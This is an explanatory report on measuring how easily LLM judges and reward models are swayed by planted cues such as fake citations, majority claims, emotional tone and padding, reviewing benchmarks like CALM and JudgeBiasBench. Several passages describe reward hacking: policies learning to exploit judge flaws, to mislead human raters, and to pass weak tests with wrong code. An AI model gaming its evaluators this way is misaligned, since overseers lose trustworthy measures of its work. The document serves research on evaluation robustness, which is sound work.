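# Measuring how easily LLM judges can be manipulated

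## What is an LLM judge, and what counts as manipulating one?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two, mostly answers from other language models. Judges now do much of the work that human raters used to do. They rank models on leaderboards, choose among several drafts of an answer, and supply the reward when developers train a new model. Developers also build reward models for these jobs, which are language models trained on people's preferences to give any answer a single number. The word "judge" on its own covers both LLM judges and reward models.

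Researchers usually cite agreement, the share of cases in which a judge's verdict matches a reference label (most often a human one), as evidence that the judge is reliable. They tend to measure it on clean data, meaning answers that nobody edited, selected or trained to score well with the judge. When a judge's scores serve as training rewards, the answers soon stop being clean, because the model being trained changes to score higher. It can do so by getting better at the task or by picking up features that the judge rewards for no good reason. The central question about LLM judges is whether high agreement on clean data predicts how well they hold up when answers are edited, selected or trained to score well.

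### How a judge reaches a verdict

The simplest judge is an ordinary chat model with a prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the usual forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives a score. Either form can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison detects finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading scales better, but its scores change more when the judge model changes.

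Some prompts require more work from the judge than others. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes one prompt under which the judge only names the answer it prefers and another under which it first writes its own answer. In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues instructed the judge not to let the order or length of the answers influence it. Still, when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65 percent of the time, the highest rate among the three judges they tried.

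A reward model has no such prompt. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers add one layer on top of a language model, and this layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. The training data are pairs in which a rater chose one answer and rejected the other, and training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

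where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Nothing in it states why the rater chose as they did, so any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers in the data can end up raising the score, including length if raters tended to pick longer answers. To compare two answers with a reward model, one scores each separately and takes the higher.

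Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 hard prompts with fixed baseline answers. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. In best-of-n, a developer samples n answers to one prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward, and the model whose answers it scores is called the policy. Lambert also describes a newer method in which an LLM judge checks each answer against a rubric specific to that prompt. For a request to suggest museum artifacts, the first item in the rubric is whether the response names exactly five. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer key, using an LLM judge in place of a program to check the result.

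### Why judges replaced human raters

The most obvious reason to use an LLM judge is money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The gap has widened since. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated about $1.30 for a human-labeled example, counting only the annotators' pay, and about one cent for a synthetic one on helpfulness tasks, including writing the conversation as well as judging it. Speed is another reason. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly".

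Some also hoped that LLM judges would be harder to persuade than human raters. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) argues that an LLM judge applies the same criteria across thousands of cases without fatigue, and it drew its panel of judges from the models that had best resisted persuasion in an earlier test. Some evidence suggests that human raters can be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to stand in for human approval, then asked people to check the answers, with a limit of three minutes for reading comprehension and ten for programming. The training barely improved correctness, but the raters' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as good, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task.

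A model judge may not escape the problem. A reward model learns from the same people and, as Wen and colleagues point out, inherits their weaknesses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that crowd-workers picked truthful answers over flattering ones less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. It also found that the Claude 2 preference model (another name for a reward model) preferred the flattering answer to a plain truthful one 95 percent of the time.

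An agreement figure made it respectable to substitute LLM judges for human raters. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85 percent of cases, while the raters agreed with each other in 81 percent, and many people still quote some version of this result. With ties counted, the figures were 66 and 63 percent, where random verdicts would reach 33. Agreement also depended heavily on the models being compared, rising from about 70 percent for models of similar strength to close to 100 percent for models far apart, so a benchmark full of unevenly matched pairs will make almost any judge look better than it is.

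The human votes in the comparison could also change. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75 percent of those cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34 percent. GPT-4 may often have been right, or its explanations may have been persuasive, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

GPT-4 is long out of date as a judge, but researchers still check judges by comparing how often they agree with humans to how often humans agree with each other. Banerjee and colleagues validated their evaluation judge on 50 comparisons per task that two of them had labeled. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the two labelers in 72 and 76 percent of cases, and the labelers agreed with each other in 80 percent. On summarization, the judge agreed with them in 78 and 66 percent of cases, while they agreed with each other in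 only 60 percent.

### Bias, error and noise

A judge can be wrong in several ways, and only some of them make it manipulable. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, which introduces the benchmark JudgeBiasBench, give a formal definition of bias. Write Q₁ and Q₂ for the quality of two answers at the task in hand. Ideally the verdict is a function of these alone:

verdict = f(Q₁, Q₂)

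In practice more gets in:

verdict = f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C)

Z stands for attributes of an answer irrelevant to the task, such as tone, padding or layout. C is the context of the judgment, for instance a line in the prompt claiming that 90 percent of people prefer the second answer. A judge is biased when changes in Z or C systematically shift its verdicts while Q stays the same.

In one example, a judge compares two answers to the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. The first is correct and only a few characters long. The second is wrong and cites an invented book, the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. If the judge prefers the second answer because of the citation, the judge is biased. The citation is a cue, meaning a feature that should not affect the verdict. Manipulability is how far cues can move a judge's verdicts without a matching change in the quality of the answer. No one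 has to intend this, because padding that a model picked up in training works as well as padding that an attacker wrote.

Error is different from bias. Suppose two answers are similar in style and length, but one gives the square root of 36 as 6 and the other gives it as 7. A judge that prefers the second has misjudged Q because it cannot do the calculation. Zhou and colleagues complain that earlier benchmarks classified such errors as bias, which confuses a judge's lack of knowledge with partiality.

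I̶n̶ practice the line is not always so clean.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was shown misled it. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand. Since GPT-4 could solve the problems, inability does not explain the failure, but a wrong answer is hardly an irrelevant attribute either.

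A policy can also gain reward for wrong answers without using any cue, if the check is too weak. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem, and the policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were still wrong.

Another weakness of the definition is that someone has to decide what belongs to Q. A citation is unnecessary in an answer about decimals but matters when the user asks for sources. Length is harder to classify because longer answers often contain more information. A test that lengthens an answer therefore measures bias only if the extra words add nothing.

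The third kind of failure is noise, where the verdict changes although the input does not. A judge's noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when it judges the same input again. Banerjee and colleagues had one judge vote 32 times on each pair of answers. On average, 91.9 percent of the votes on a pair matched its majority for helpfulness, and 88.1 percent for summarization, so two votes on the same pair would differ at most about 15 percent of the time for helpfulness and 22 percent for summarization. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers between votes, so part of this disagreement is position bias, and the true noise floor is probably lower. Still, if a tester adds a cue and a tenth of the verdicts flip, the result doesn't show much until the tester knows how many would have flipped without the cue.

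A judge with low noise isn't necessarily a good one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. The bias is worrying for training because it pushes the same way each time, whereas noise tends to average out over many examples.

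### Four levels of pressure

How much a judge's bias matters depends on how strongly something exploits it. In the mildest case, the features that trigger the bias occur naturally, since some answers in any collection are longer or more neatly laid out than others. A researcher can check whether the judge favors those answers more than their quality warrants. Because such features often accompany quality, a judge can rely on them and still agree well with people.

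At the next level, a tester plants the cue. For example, in *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a fake citation to the weaker of two answers and compared the verdicts before and after. This method isolates the effect of one cue, but it can only test cues that the tester thought of.

Best-of-n removes that limit. It picks the top-scoring answer out of n, which favors whatever raises the score, whether or not the answer deserves it, so nobody needs to know the judge's weakness in advance. This is the first level with optimization pressure, meaning selection or training that favors whatever the judge scores highly. Best-of-n can still only choose among answers that the model already produces.

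Training against the judge goes furthest because it changes the policy itself. A flawed pattern that first appeared in one of a thousand answers can become the normal way of answering if it earns more reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward through flaws in the judge without doing the task better. To detect it, they need a gold judge, a standard that is separate from the training judge that supplies the reward, and more trusted. A pattern's exposure is how often it appears when training starts, multiplied by how often it fools the judge. A pattern that appears in 30 percent of answers and fools the judge 10 percent of the time therefore brings in more undeserved reward than one that appears in 1 percent and nearly always succeeds.

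Many of these training experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in the original work, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes moderate. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second large model to estimate the expected score. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it uses the group average instead.

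Because of the division by the standard deviation, a judge's slight preference for padding trains the policy as strongly as a large one when the answers in a group are otherwise equal. For example, if four answers are equally good but one is padded, and the judge scores the padded one 7 and the others 6, the padded answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. The advantages would be exactly the same if the judge had scored the padded answer 10.

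## How do bias frameworks plant a cue and measure its effect?

A bias framework is a standard procedure for testing a judge on many cues. The tester plants each cue in an answer or in the judge's prompt, then compares the judge's verdicts before and after.

Ye and colleagues released one such framework, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), in October 2024, and Zhou and colleagues released JudgeBiasBench in March 2026. The two frameworks differ in where they plant the cue and in which changed verdicts they count against the judge, so their numbers measure different things.

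### CALM: judge, edit, judge again

CALM covers 12 biases. Four concern the answer's length, its emotional tone, a fake citation in it, or a flaw in its reasoning. Four more concern extra information in the judge's prompt: a claim that most people prefer one answer, the name of the model that wrote an answer, a social identity for its author, or an irrelevant remark that Assistant A loves eating pasta. The last four concern the order of the answers, whether the judge reasons step by step, whether it favors its own answers, and whether its score changes when it is told that an answer is a revision.

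Ye and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with fixed instructions to edit answers. To plant a citation, the model made up a plausible book from a template with a random surname, a random year and a title related to the topic. In one example, the question asks for the dot product of two short vectors, and the edited answer cites page 45 of an invented *Understanding Basic Arithmetic* for its result, 11. To test length, they instructed GPT-4-Turbo to expand the weaker answer without going beyond what the original covered.

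For tests of length, tone and reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a good answer and a weaker one to each of 500 mathematics and science questions. For most other tests, the researchers used up to 439 answer pairs from public preference datasets, where the two answers tend to be closer in quality.

The judge first gives a verdict y on the original pair. In a second round it sees the original pair again, giving y′, and the edited pair, giving ŷ. Over n pairs,

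robustness rate = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ = y]

consistency rate = (1/n) Σ 1[y′ = y]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The consistency rate is one minus the noise floor. It matters here because the researchers ran the judges at temperature 0.7, a setting that makes a model's output partly random, so some verdicts would change without any edit.

A few tests depart from this scheme. In one, the edit makes the better answer's reasoning chaotic, so the judge should change its verdict, and a change counts as correct. Zhou and colleagues count this among the tests that mistake error for bias. To measure self-preference, Ye and colleagues compared the score a judge gave its own answers with the score other judges gave them. Their original formula took the absolute value of the difference, which gave ChatGPT an error rate of 8.9 percent even though it had scored its own answers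 lower than the others had (5.21 against 5.72). Their 2025 version kept the sign and revised the other judges' average, and ChatGPT's figure became −16.6 percent.

### JudgeBiasBench: put the cue in the worse answer

Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs of answers for each of 12 cues from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. With these labels, a tester can tell whether a changed verdict went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

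Seven of the cues are stylistic: length, citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional language, and concrete details such as numbers and technical terms. For these, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrites both answers, weakening or removing the cue in the better one and adding it to the worse one, while keeping everything else as close to the original as it can. This is a harsher test than adding a citation to one answer, because changing both answers increases the contrast between them.

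The other five cues need little or no rewriting. The tester can tell the judge that most people prefer the worse answer, or show the worse answer first. The tester can also insert "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the better answer and the worse one, so that the worse answer looks like a considered correction. The last two cues are short prefixes to the better answer that state its author's gender or race.

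Rewriting can improve a bad answer by accident. Zhou and colleagues describe a case from their training data in which a user writes "I want to argue with you", and the better answer agrees and asks for a topic. When the rewriter added attractive formatting to the worse answer, it produced a useful guide to debating that was better than the other answer. To catch such cases in the test set, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro compare the answers again in every pair with a stylistic or identity cue, and kept a pair only if Gemini's verdict still matched the original human label. About a third of the 4,500 pairs failed this check.

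The score is the Bias Sensitivity Rate. Write t for the human label, o for the judge's verdict on the original pair and b for its verdict on the edited pair. Then

sensitivity = Σ 1[o = t and b ≠ t] / Σ 1[o = t]

In words, it is the share of originally correct verdicts that turn wrong once the cue is there.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge evaluates 1,000 pairs and gets 750 right. After the tester plants a cue, 75 of the correct verdicts become wrong and 30 of the wrong ones become correct. When the judge sees the original pairs again, 60 verdicts change.

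| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75 / 750 | 10% |
| Robustness | (1,000 − 75 − 30) / 1,000 | 0.895 |
| Consistency | (1,000 − 60) / 1,000 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy loss | 75.0% − 70.5% | 4.5 points |

The sensitivity of 10 percent includes noise. A rerun should leave accuracy about the same, so of the 60 verdicts it changes, roughly 30 should go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The 30 that go from right to wrong would give even an unbiased judge a sensitivity of 4 percent, so the cue explains only about 6 of the 10 points.

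The robustness of 0.895 doesn't show whether the edit made the judge more or less accurate. It would be the same if 30 verdicts had changed from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right, which would mean the edit had helped. It also doesn't depend on how accurate the judge was before the edit. A judge that always picks the first answer is wrong about half the time, but it has a robustness of 1 against anything planted in the answers and a sensitivity of 0.

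The consistency of 0.94 is the noise floor only for identical inputs. Rewording an answer can also change a verdict, even if the new wording contains no cue. Measuring that effect would require a placebo edit, in which the same model rephrases both answers and adds nothing. None of these measures includes this control.

The accuracy loss is the best guide to the net harm, because random changes in the two directions tend to cancel. It is also easy to test. Zhou and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the two counts:

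χ² = (|75 − 30| − 1)² / (75 + 30) ≈ 18.4

Chance alone would push this statistic above 3.84 only one time in twenty. But the 4.5-point loss doesn't show that 105 verdicts changed. If a cue makes the judge favor an answer in some pairs and reject it in others, the effects cancel in the average, yet a policy trained against the judge could learn to use the cue only where it helps.

### What CALM found in 2024

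The robustness figures for fake citations and majority claims make sense only next to the consistency rate for the same kind of data.

| Judge | Consistency | Robustness, fake citation | Robustness, majority claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.688 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.638 |
| GPT-4o | 0.925 | 0.787 | 0.791 |
| GLM-4 | 0.884 | 0.796 | 0.690 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.915 | 0.865 | 0.610 |
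| Qwen2-72B | 0.904 | 0.779 | 0.710 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed 15 percent of its verdicts when fake citations were added (a robustness of 0.846), but it also changed 14 percent when nothing was different, so there is hardly any sign that the citations mattered. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred one answer, Claude-3.5's robustness fell to 0.610, against a consistency of 0.915, and that gap of 30 points is far too large to be noise. The size of the claimed majority made little difference, with a robustness of 0.563 at 60 percent and 0.627 at 90 percent. When Ye and colleagues asked Claude-3.5 to look for bias, it correctly identified majority claims 92 percent of the time.

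Smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. The researchers tested both cues on 150 pairs, so sampling error alone is around 6 points either way.

The results on emotional tone show why the direction of a bias matters. The researchers rewrote either the better or the worse answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and Claude-3.5's overall robustness of 0.660 is the average over these eight conditions. Its robustness was at least 0.970 when the worse answer was emotional. When the better answer was emotional, it was 0.609 for cheerful and about 0.26 for each of the other three tones. The simplest explanation is that Claude-3.5 was biased against emotional answers. Making the worse answer less appealing leaves the verdict unchanged, which the robustness rate counts as resistance to bias. Half of the conditions in the overall average could therefore hardly reveal this bias.

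Ye and colleagues also found that cues had more effect on the preference pairs than on the mathematics and science pairs. They suggest that a verdict is easier to overturn when the two answers are close in quality. The consistency rates fit this explanation, ranging from 0.970 to 0.999 on the mathematics and science pairs and from 0.856 to 0.925 on the preference pairs. A judge will therefore look more robust on any dataset with wide gaps in quality, just as it agrees more with people on such datasets.

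### What JudgeBiasBench found in 2026

Zhou and colleagues tested 11 LLM judges and seven reward models. Overall sensitivity ranged from 10.2 percent for Claude-3.7-Sonnet to 42.4 percent for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. Reward models score each answer separately, so the tests of answer order, majority claims and the inserted "wait" don't apply to them, and their totals cover 3,004 pairs instead of 4,504. The last column below is calculated from the two counts before it.

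| Judge | Clean accuracy | Sensitivity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 |
| Prometheus-7B | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | 20.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | 14.2 |

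The last two rows, both reward models, are evidence on whether agreement with people predicts robustness. The two models are indistinguishable by accuracy on clean pairs. With the cues in place, one loses 1.5 points of accuracy (just short of significance on McNemar's test, p = 0.056) and the other loses 14.2. Choosing between them by clean accuracy would give an even chance of picking the one that is much easier to manipulate.

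Zhou and colleagues rightly conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee robustness, but in their data the more accurate LLM judges also tend to be less sensitive. Across the 11 judges, the rank correlation between higher accuracy and lower sensitivity is 0.93. The seven reward models show no such pattern, but their accuracies all lie between 79.3 and 83.1 percent. Accuracy on clean pairs therefore predicts sensitivity quite well when judges differ widely in accuracy, but is of little use when they are about equally accurate. Part of the relationship may also come from noise, because a noisy judge makes more mistakes on clean pairs and changes more of its correct verdicts.

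Zhou and colleagues did not subtract the verdict changes that a rerun alone would have produced, which matters most for the strongest judges. In CALM, Claude-3.5 changed 8.5 percent of its verdicts on preference pairs when it judged them again. If Claude-3.7-Sonnet were equally noisy on these pairs, chance would turn about 5 percent of its correct verdicts wrong, which is half of its measured sensitivity. McNemar's test shows that the changes lean significantly toward wrong verdicts for almost all the judges, so the bias is real. The test doesn't correct the sensitivity rate for noise, but repeated runs would. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) ran each judge five times on Arena-Hard without any edits and used the variation between runs as its baseline.

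Variation between reruns would not explain every changed verdict, though. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, yet the Skywork model in the table changed 243 verdicts from wrong to right, even though the cues were meant to make it favor the worse answer. Either some cues had the opposite effect, or the rewriting changed the answers in ways unrelated to the cue. A placebo edit would reveal the effect of such unrelated changes.

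The overall figures also average over very different weaknesses. The same Skywork model had a sensitivity of 3.6 percent to citations, 20.4 percent to formatting and 21.1 percent to statements of race. Bias can affect the clean accuracy too. In the test of answer order, the better answer always comes first in the original pair. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 83.0 percent of those pairs right but only 57.4 percent of the original pairs in the majority-claim test. The gap is most likely due to the model favoring the first answer.

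### Training a judge to resist the cues

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the bias through training. For existing training pairs, they had GPT-4o write extra rejected answers that each contained a subtle error and a prominent cue. The LLM judges first learned from GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples per cue. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for output in the wrong format.

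For reward models they used a loss that compares the chosen answer with all the rejected ones at once:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ is the score of the original rejected answer, and the sᵢ are the scores of the extra rejected answers with cues. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences between scores. Without the extra answers and with τ = 1, this is the standard reward-model loss, −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻).

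The results compare bias-aware training with training on ordinary preference data. RewardBench and JudgeBench are general tests of how well a judge picks the better answer.

| Judge and training | Sensitivity | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with cues | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B LLM judge, ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 80.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B LLM judge, bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 79.7% | 49.7% |
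| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 90.6% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 89.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 89.9% | 56.6% |

Sensitivity fell by about half for the LLM judge and by more for the reward models. All three lost between 2.6 and 4.0 points on JudgeBench, while their RewardBench scores barely changed. Most of the benefit came from the new data. The ordinary reward models in the table were trained with a hinge loss, max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻)), which drops to zero once the chosen answer leads by a fixed margin m. Adding the new data while keeping the hinge loss cut the Qwen reward model's sensitivity from 33.3 to 14.4 percent and raised its JudgeBench score by 2.2 points, so its JudgeBench drop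 may come from combining the data with the new loss.

Larger shares of bias-aware data did harm. The LLM judge in the table was trained on one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, its sensitivity was no lower (11.9 percent), and it scored 53.2 percent on RMB, another general benchmark, compared with 61.6 percent with no bias-aware data.

After bias-aware training, the Llama reward model did better on pairs with a planted cue (83.7 percent) than on the clean versions of those pairs (77.2 percent). A judge that had learned to ignore the cues should do about equally well on both. The model probably learned that a cue marks the worse answer, which is true of every stylistic cue in both the training data and the test. The filter may have contributed by keeping pairs in which the order of quality stayed clear after rewriting. A judge that penalizes citations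 is still influenced by them, so it would be unfair to good answers that need them, and a policy trained against it could learn to leave out sources that users want. JudgeBiasBench can't detect this problem because its stylistic cues never appear in the better answer.

### Do the edits leave quality unchanged?

All of these measures assume that the edit adds the cue and nothing else. Zhou and colleagues asked two doctoral students to check 100 pairs from the filtered test set. They found that the rewriting planted the intended cue in 95 percent of the pairs and kept the better answer better in 97 percent. With only 12 to 16 pairs per cue, the check could catch a badly broken edit but provided little evidence about any single cue. The weakest result was for formatting, where the better answer remained better in 14 of 16 pairs.

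A more basic problem is that the students were only asked whether the better answer was still better. The definition of bias requires quality to stay fixed, but an edit can narrow the quality gap between two answers without reversing it. Removing concrete details from a good answer and adding them to a bad one might well narrow it. A judge that then changes its verdict is partly responding to quality. Zhou and colleagues report that every reward model gave the better answer a smaller lead after the edits (for one older Skywork model, the average lead fell from 8.23 to 5.76), and they treat this as further evidence of bias. But a real narrowing of the quality gap would also shrink the lead.

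Two years later, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) separately checked CALM's edits by having GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 compare each edited answer with its original. An edit passed if both models found the final answer and the substance unchanged, except for flawed-reasoning edits, which were supposed to make the substance worse. Between 83 and 100 percent of the edits passed for every type except invented quotations from famous people, where only 6 percent did. The two models agreed on just 55 percent of the quotations, so it isn't clear how bad these edits are, but results that depend on them are unreliable. CALM's averages for citations don't depend on them much. Without the quotations, GPT-4-Turbo's robustness would be 0.848 instead of 0.846.

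Emotional tone is harder to settle by checking the substance. In one of the cases that Ye and colleagues print, the question is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". Claude-3.5 preferred the plainer answer until the researchers made it angry, with remarks such as "not rocket science" and "Get it right!". The judge still described it as more precise but switched to the other answer because the tone might put users off. Subramanian concludes that reactions like this are a bias. But if the task is to help a person, it is reasonable to prefer an answer that doesn't scold them. An invented source is a much clearer case, since it should never make an answer better. (Both versions of the plainer answer also place "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, and the judge missed the mistake both times, so the example contains an error as well as a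 possible bias.)

### Does filtering with another model favor similar judges?

Gemini-2.5-Pro's filter removed edits that had reversed the quality of the answers, but it also kept only the pairs on which Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the right verdict despite the cue. Gemini-2.5-Pro would therefore make almost no mistakes on those pairs, and judges with similar habits would also find them easier than other judges would. Zhou and colleagues had no Gemini model among their 18 judges, which avoids the most obvious unfairness, but they couldn't rule out a smaller advantage for judges that resemble Gemini-2.5-Pro.

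The filter also threw away pairs in which the cue had fooled a strong judge, which are the pairs a tester most wants to find. The remaining pairs seem to be easier. Claude-3.7-Sonnet's clean accuracy was 79 to 95 percent on the nine filtered sets and 74 to 80 percent on the three sets that skipped the filter. The measured sensitivity of strong judges to the stylistic cues is therefore probably too low.

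Zhou and colleagues compared two filters on their training data. GPT-4o had both written and checked the extra answers in that data, so they repeated the check with Qwen3-235B, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 83.7 percent of cases, and the researchers concluded that the choice of model had limited practical impact. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o had discarded only 11.9 percent of the cases, so a filter that approved everything would have agreed with it 88.1 percent of the time.

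A filter can also raise the measured error rate. *BiasScope* (2026) describes JudgeBench-Pro, for which the researchers generated 6,200 biased variants of 620 JudgeBench pairs. They used Qwen3-32B to select difficult variants and then checked by hand that the wrong verdicts came from bias. On the resulting benchmark, GPT-4o was wrong 74.7 percent of the time and the most robust model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, 20.4 percent. This selection favors variants that had already misled a judge, while Gemini's filter in JudgeBiasBench favors pairs that had not, which helps explain why these rates look high next to the sensitivities in JudgeBiasBench. The rate at which cues fool judges in general lies somewhere between the two benchmarks' results, but it can't be determined from either one.

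### Do newer judges resist the same cues?

Both frameworks tested judges that are now old. The six in CALM date from the first half of 2024 or earlier, and even the strongest in JudgeBiasBench, such as Claude-3.7-Sonnet and o4-mini, are several generations behind current models. In November 2026, Subramanian tested newer judges on 150 pairs from each of four sets of edits that Ye and colleagues had released. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5, and GPT-5.6 both with and without reasoning.

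The newer judges did no better. Adding an invented book to the weaker answer changed 29 to 33 percent of their verdicts, and adding an invented web address changed 27 to 32 percent. In 2024, the same kinds of edit changed 14 and 12 percent of Claude-3.5's verdicts. The comparison is loose because Subramanian used a different sample and decided separately which answer should get each edit. The new figures also lack a consistency rate, but noise probably explains only a small part of them, at least for the judges that reason. Those judges changed at most 2.6 percent of their verdicts when Subramanian swapped the order of the answers on JudgeBench, although JudgeBench answers are easier to tell apart than typical preference pairs.

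Emotional tone had an even larger effect. When the better answer sounded angry, fearful or sad, the newer judges kept their verdict in only 9 to 42 percent of cases. A cheerful tone in the weaker answer changed fewer than a tenth of verdicts, so these judges still show the difference between negative and cheerful tones that was hidden in CALM's 2024 averages.

Reasoning improved accuracy much more than resistance to fake citations. It raised GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench from 84.4 to 93.1 percent, but its robustness to invented books only from 67 to 71 percent. Kev-4B, a small model that picks an answer without writing any text, was the most robust judge in this part of the experiment but one of the least accurate elsewhere. It kept its verdict in 76 percent of cases when the weaker answer cited an invented book, compared with 69 percent for Opus 5.5. On JudgeBench, it got 66.6 percent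 of pairs right, compared with 94.7 percent for Opus.

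## How much do length and formatting still sway judges?

Length still sways some LLM judges in some tests but not in others. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). In other tests from 2026, some judges often picked a padded answer over one that was equally good or better.

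### A correlation close to zero

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026 from models by nine providers, ranging from small ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured agreement on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, but measured the effect of length only on MT-Bench, using 2,391 pairs with human verdicts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers correlated the difference in length with the verdict. The correlation ranged from 0.0004 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini.

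With this many pairs, the sampling error is about 0.02, so no judge's correlation is detectably different from zero or from the other judges' correlations. The result could also be an artifact of the script. If the script swaps the lengths when it swaps the order but still records which answer won, the results from the two orders cancel, and any consistent judge gets a correlation near zero. The researchers plan to release the raw verdicts, which would show whether this happened.

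Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing. They used one pairwise rubric, and they switched off or limited reasoning in most of the models that normally reason. Even so, they recommend that people who validate judges "no longer foreground verbosity bias" under standard pairwise rubrics. Their Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, a checklist to complete before deploying a judge, has five steps:

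1. Report Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, next to any agreement figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders, and report how far the first answer's win rate is from 50 percent.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If the judge's reliability across repeats is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10.

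The last step is there because Qwen 3 8B had both the highest reliability (0.992) and the worst position bias (0.192). None of the steps tests for length or formatting bias, so a judge could pass all five and still prefer padded answers.

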